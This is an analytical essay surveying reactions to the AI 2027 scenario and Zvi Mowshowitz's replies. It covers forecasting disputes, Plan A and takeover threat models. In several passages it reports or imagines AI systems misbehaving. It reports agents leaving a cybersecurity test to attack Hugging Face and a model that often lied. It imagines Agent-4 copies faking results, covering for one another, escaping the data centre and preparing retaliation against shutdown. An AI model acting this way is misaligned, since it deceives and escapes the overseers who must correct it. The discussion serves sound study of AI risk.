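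Patel saw reason for optimism because language models now understand plain requests quite well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, had worried that an AI might disastrously misunderstand what people told it they wanted. Zvi agreed that the models' understanding was a pleasant surprise but denied that it solved the original problem. Today's models follow the rough spirit of a request, and since they are not very powerful, small errors in interpretation do little harm. A much more capable AI would pursue its interpretation much harder, in situations where common sense is a worse guide. Customers would also want agents that finish the task, which gives companies a reason to train away some of the looseness that makes current models safe. In Zvi's view, telling the AI to follow the spirit of the request does not help, because "the spirit of the request" is itself an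 imperfect specification.

A more capable AI should also be better at working out what people mean and at noticing when it ought to ask. Zvi's argument that greater capability makes the remaining errors more dangerous fails if this understanding improves faster than the AI's power, and he does not show that it won't.

A better argument for his conclusion is that an AI can understand what people want without acting on it. Agent-4 fully understands OpenBrain's rules and treats them as an obstacle. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zvi said in August that the model would have known within seconds, if asked, that its users did not want this, but it never stopped to ask. If he is right about what it knew, understanding its users' wishes did not prevent the attack.

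David Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as Davidad, cut his estimate of the chance of doom from around 70% to under 5%. He thinks that training on written principles makes models good, that heavy training on automatically checked tasks makes them bad, and that customers will push companies towards training on principles. Zvi also places much of his hope in training on principles, but he doubted that customers would push companies towards it. He said people kept using OpenAI's o3, although it often lied, because it was the best reasoning model available.

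### Losing control of aligned AI

Zvi said in August that even a 95% chance of alignment would mean at least a 5% chance of doom, and possibly more, because humans can also lose control to AIs that do what their users ask.

This is *gradual disempowerment*, and he had seen a small version of it in the authors' wargame. When his group had superintelligent advisers, everyone listened to them. He thought real leaders would do the same, since the advice would be better than their own judgement, and anyone who refused it would lose to rivals who accepted. As this continued, AIs would come to make the important decisions without having deceived or attacked anyone. He also did not think competition among the AIs would protect people, because humans would be harmed in the conflict if the AIs fought each other instead of cooperating.

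One game among people already interested in AI risk is weak evidence about how governments would behave. The competitive argument does not depend on the game, but it assumes that people cannot agree to keep some decisions for themselves, and aligned advisers might help them agree. Zvi expected widespread superintelligence to make it easier to coordinate against people who use AI to cause harm, and he did not explain why it would not also help people reach this kind of agreement.

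Coordination is also dangerous, because whoever can steer the future can abuse that power. The slowdown ending avoids gradual disempowerment largely by leaving a very small group in charge. Zvi considers this trade-off unavoidable. In August he said that people tend to choose the danger they understand, so those who fear concentrated power rule it out without noticing that this also rules out the solutions to gradual disempowerment.

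### China, government and Plan A

Kokotajlo thought the United States had to reach advanced AI before China without racing at full speed, which he called threading a needle. Zvi replied that nobody knows whether this is possible. He has long disliked describing AI as a race with China, mainly because people use the idea to dismiss any safety measure. By 2026 he accepted that a serious proposal had to use this language because Washington uses it, even though China had not centralised its AI projects as the scenario predicted.

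He was also wary of government control, and in April 2025 he did not want nationalization. He trusted the heads of the AI companies more than the politicians, but not clearly more than career national security officials, whom he expected to take the dangers seriously if political leaders left them in place. He based this partly on private conversations, which readers cannot check. He supported rules on transparency, legal liability and government expertise that left technical methods to the companies.

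In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with its own answer to the race, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Unlike AI 2027, it is a recommendation. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They share research, jointly control the chip supply and audit data centres, so that each can check that the other is keeping the deal. Each can also destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. AI development continues until systems match the top human experts, then pauses while society adapts.

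Zvi said he was not endorsing Plan A, but he wanted people to work on it seriously. When people objected that America or China would never agree, he answered that peace treaties often look impossible until someone signs them. He conceded that there might be no deal both sides could accept if China insisted on equality and America on staying ahead. The technology writer Ramez Naam called the controls on computing a recipe for authoritarianism. Zvi thought the comparison with the worst governments of the twentieth century was hyperbolic, given how many restrictions free countries already impose, but he agreed that the controls would have real downsides. He wrote that adopting Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

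He gave more weight to the objection that alignment may be too hard for the plan to work. The plan requires alignment to be hard enough to justify such a burdensome agreement, but easy enough to solve before the agreement breaks down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that alignment was that easy and hoped Plan A would instead persuade leaders to shut down AI development altogether.

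In August, Zvi proposed a more modest first step: an antitrust waiver so that companies could test each other's models and make safety agreements, followed by similar talks with China. He said he would advocate a global pause if AI research became largely automated and AIs began improving themselves, or if a biological or cyber threat became unmanageable. Three months later, when METR's findings were available, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

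## How did others receive the scenario, and how did Zvi answer them?

Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched the launch interview, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo appeared on podcasts as different as the *New York Times*'s Hard Fork and Glenn Beck's show. By June 2025 a YouTube video about the scenario had millions of views. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours also made a video version, *We're not ready for superintelligence*.

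The scenario also reached the White House. Ross Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. But in both of the scenario's endings, China does continue and its AI turns out to be misaligned, so refusing to pause gains China less than Vance feared.

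There was little Chinese-language coverage, and most posts got few views or comments. Some writers took the scenario seriously as a forecast, while others called it alarmist or treated it as science fiction. Several gave the same wrong page count, 76 instead of 71, which suggests they copied one another. The scenario's website was accessible in China without special software.

### Can a forecast help to cause what it predicts?

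Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objected to the project's basic aim of predicting AI outcomes accurately. She called this "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", because readers new to the subject would see a smooth story by credentialed forecasters and conclude that the events were inevitable. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a Reboot podcast, she said the authors should have identified what drives AI progress and where people could change its direction. Instead, a couple of committee votes in the story decide between extinction and a golden age. She also found it hard to connect particular claims in the story to the research behind them.

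According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he didn't expect the scenario to influence events that much. He said policy recommendations would come later and would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. He also assumed there were no adults in the room, so he preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence and asked why the group had not waited and published everything together.

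She was probably right about the scenario's influence, given who read it. It is much less clear that the influence was harmful, since an alarming forecast can also prompt people to prevent what it describes. But the authors did not publish their recommendations until Plan A in 2026, so the scenario's first readers saw the problem without the authors' proposed solution.

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took up the same worry in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own views, not the institute's. He agreed that nobody should assume that countries have to race or that they can't make binding agreements. But he thought forecasters should tell the truth, and he found the race ending far more believable than the slowdown. Zvi's defence of forecasting in June also supports telling the truth, since he held that people make better decisions when others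 share their probabilities and reasons.

Some objected that the scenario puts American interests first. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, described one ending as utopia from an American perspective and the other as annihilation from anyone's perspective. A reader of Zvi's second April post became more pessimistic because, even in the good ending, alignment seemed to mean advancing American interests, which left out the reader's own children.

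The blogger SE Gyges read the scenario as serving OpenAI's fundraising. In the LessWrong discussion *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter called S.K. pointed out that the authors say they hope their story does not come true, and that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety. Gyges answered that leaving proves at least one serious disagreement, but not that Kokotajlo had stopped relying on OpenAI's assumptions. This is a fair point about where beliefs come from, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are wrong. The person who shared the essay on LessWrong as *AGI Probably Not 2027* recommended it, but thought Gyges had misread the fictional OpenBrain as a name for OpenAI, a mistake casual readers could easily make.

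### A closer and messier race

Harms agreed with most of the scenario. In his most likely story, humans lost control in 2028 instead of late 2027, a difference he called nitpicking. But he expected more bottlenecks, fiercer competition and a world that was "more crazy".

Harms thought the scenario's biggest mistake was giving one American company a lead of three months or more. Good ideas spread quickly because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal them. Companies also have to release strong models to attract staff and investors, which makes it hard to keep an Agent-3 secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, and that during very fast progress even a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability. Their reply depends on the fast takeoff. If AI research speeds up only moderately,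 a lead of a few months stays small, and the crowded race Harms expected is the better guess.

Harms also doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" in 2026. He thought societies usually change their minds gradually, and that China was content to follow closely and copy algorithms. His prediction has been more accurate than the scenario's, by the authors' own grading.

A writer called Yitzi wrote an alternative to AI 2027 in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors accepted that this could happen and gave an example in which a crash, a war and unrest each have a 30% chance. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so at least one is likely even though each is unlikely. A story that always takes the most likely next step leaves out all three.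 Harms predicted that people would therefore look back on AI 2027 as too fast, and he wished the authors had warned readers of this more prominently.

The authors were less worried about tariffs. Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that tariffs could add 15–17% to the cost of a leading AI data centre. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 17% loss equals about six weeks' growth.

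Anton Leicht argued that AI progress would slow itself down as start-ups turned into corporate service providers, customers used computing power that could have gone to research, and the public turned against the technology. The authors answered that their intelligence explosion takes only about a year and happens mostly out of public view, before these effects become strong. Leicht had anticipated this and replied that investors would want to see successful products before paying for ever larger data centres. A reader of Zvi's post wanted to see a version in which a recession makes OpenBrain's funders insist on selling Agent-2 and cutting back research. The authors thought private demonstrations would keep investors paying for a year, and noted that Safe Superintelligence had reached a $30 billion valuation without a product.

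### One slow step

Steve Newman's objection came from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes 99% of research instantaneous and 1% still happens at human speed. Research as a whole then goes only 100 times as fast. The authors' takeoff forecast compresses about a century of ordinary progress into a year or so, with a speed-up that Newman put at about 250 times. For that, the unaccelerated part cannot exceed 0.4%. Newman thought at least one bottleneck would be bigger than this.

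The authors endorsed a reply by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that by the time of the largest speed-ups, the scenario's AIs are better than the best human researchers at every part of the job, so no part remains that only people can do. Greenblatt conceded that computing power for experiments could still be a bottleneck, but thought better judgement could get far more from the same chips. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company is 10 times better at using computing power than the median one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by two such gaps would be 100 (10 × 10) times better than that employee.

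Greenblatt's first point is correct given the scenario's definitions, and it narrows the dispute to chips. His second point extends a guess about human differences well beyond human ability, where nobody has data.

Another critic, who had commented on an early draft, began to disagree with the story at June 2027, when OpenBrain has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This critic expected people still to be better at tasks lasting a week or more, because feedback on such tasks is slow and experiments take a lot of computing power. The critic also expected some copies of Agent-4 to manipulate their results and others to cover for them, so that people would spend much of their time looking for groups of misbehaving copies. Zvi had argued that near-identical AIs would coordinate much better than people. That may be true, but better coordination would also help them hide bad work.

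### Why does nobody fight back?

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, asked why Agent-4 does nothing when OpenBrain catches it. Dai pointed out that Agent-4 knows the methods for detecting misalignment and could read the company's network traffic, yet it lets people lock the memory its copies share. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He replied that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, or the committee might act before Agent-4 found out, and that trying to escape earlier would have been very risky. He added that the race ending shows what happens if Agent-4 succeeds through persuasion, so the objection could count only against the slowdown ending.

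Harms thought Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 and learned that a committee might shut it down, so it would have copied itself out of the data centre and set up retaliation in case anyone tried. He expected some countries to offer it a home in return for its help. That makes the slowdown ending even less likely, and Harms, like Zvi, already thought it needed too much luck.

Buterin doubted that human defenders would be as helpless as the race ending requires, and he thought biological extinction was far less certain than the scenario makes it. Even Harms thought AI 2027 exaggerated the danger of mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. He expected mirror bacteria to be a powerful but stoppable weapon.

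How much this helps depends on when the attack comes. By 2030 in the race ending, people would have to rely on the attacker for their defence. Harms thought an AI in this position would not need a bioweapon. Buterin's objection is stronger if several independent AIs stay close in ability, as Harms's own picture of the race suggests they might, because people could then use some of them against the others.

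### Betting on the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues invited sceptics to bet and soon confirmed two offers. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028, with the technology executive Guillermo Rauch as judge. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit gets $100 if he is right as of April 2028 and pays $800 if he is wrong.

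At those odds, the authors profit on average if their chance of winning is more than one in nine. The post announcing the bet nevertheless included a joke that they were "basically giving money away to Jan," a compliment to the earlier forecast, which set a very high standard for the new one.

The terms name Zvi as a possible judge, along with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth, and the top three AIs at the time. Zvi isn't neutral, since he had helped the project get funding. The harder problem is deciding what counts as accuracy in a story with hundreds of details. In his second April post, Zvi predicted a lot of disagreement over this unless the scenario turned out completely wrong. But one of his readers expected that if events came close to the scenario, there would be little to argue about by 2028. Huang's interviewer at Reboot suspected that if a predicted event didn't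 happen, the authors would say the general trend still held.

Basch's bet avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns one milestone and one date. But the authors complained that most of the offers they received were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They wanted conditional bets on what would follow an explosion, which would test the rest of the scenario.

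### How good does a forecast have to be?

titotal's essay of June 2025 made a broader complaint than its technical objections. titotal had seen people base life decisions on what the essay called "shoddy toy models". Physicists generally want a model to have a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data before anyone acts on it, and titotal thought the timelines model had neither. The essay offered no alternative forecast, because titotal thought precise yearly predictions would only make people overconfident.

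Zvi replied that people cannot wait for a better model before making decisions. He said that nobody can forecast human affairs with the precision of physics, and that without a rough model people fall back on invented numbers or a general feeling. He agreed that a forecast must meet some minimum standard, not just be the least bad one available, but he thought this one met it.

He was right that a person has to act on some estimate, but some decisions need a more precise estimate than others. Later corrections moved the date from one of the model's two methods by more than two years. Someone who saves less for retirement because of a forecast for 2027 is relying on precision that the model never had. But there is good reason to learn about AI risk whether superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2032.

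Zvi argued that uncertainty means AI could arrive either earlier or later than forecast. A reader objected that, as of June 2025, AI that was forecast for mid-2027 could arrive at most two years early but could arrive decades late. More uncertainty therefore tends to move the average date later, even if the most likely date stays the same.

Zvi praised the substance of titotal's essay but objected to the word "bad" in its title. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word because many people read only titles, and titotal wanted to tell the wider community that AI 2027's models did not deserve their prestige. Zvi answered that a critic should aim to be helpful, not to lower somebody's status. He also listed titotal's recent headlines, several of them sceptical of AI, and hinted that titotal had an agenda. That was a poor argument, since Zvi had accepted many of the criticisms. Another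 participant wanted the same standard applied to AI 2027, arguing that a gripping story about the end of the world also persuades people by means other than evidence.

The economist Tyler Cowen publicized titotal's essay under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". He had argued for years that people worried about AI catastrophe should build formal models and submit to traditional peer review, and he felt vindicated. Zvi called this absurd: "This is the peer! This is the review!" A qualified critic had checked the code, shown the authors a draft and published the faults. Lifland had updated the model and offered titotal a $500 bounty. The essay scored higher on LessWrong than any post Zvi had written. Zvi considered traditional peer review completely broken by comparison.

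One of his readers replied that journals review work before publication for a good reason. Most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before titotal's corrections appeared. Formal review also requires authors to declare conflicts of interest and set their method in advance, which an exchange of blog posts does not.

Defenders of the project pointed out that it had been reviewed before publication. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had commented on successive drafts, and one participant called it the most intensive round of feedback they had seen on any big writing project. But the feedback was mainly on the story. The team later said that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario, and that almost none of the reviewers who were sent the model's write-up had looked at it. The team had asked a few forecasters to review the write-up specifically, but mainly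 wanted them to estimate the model's inputs. None of the reviewers raised the problems that titotal found.
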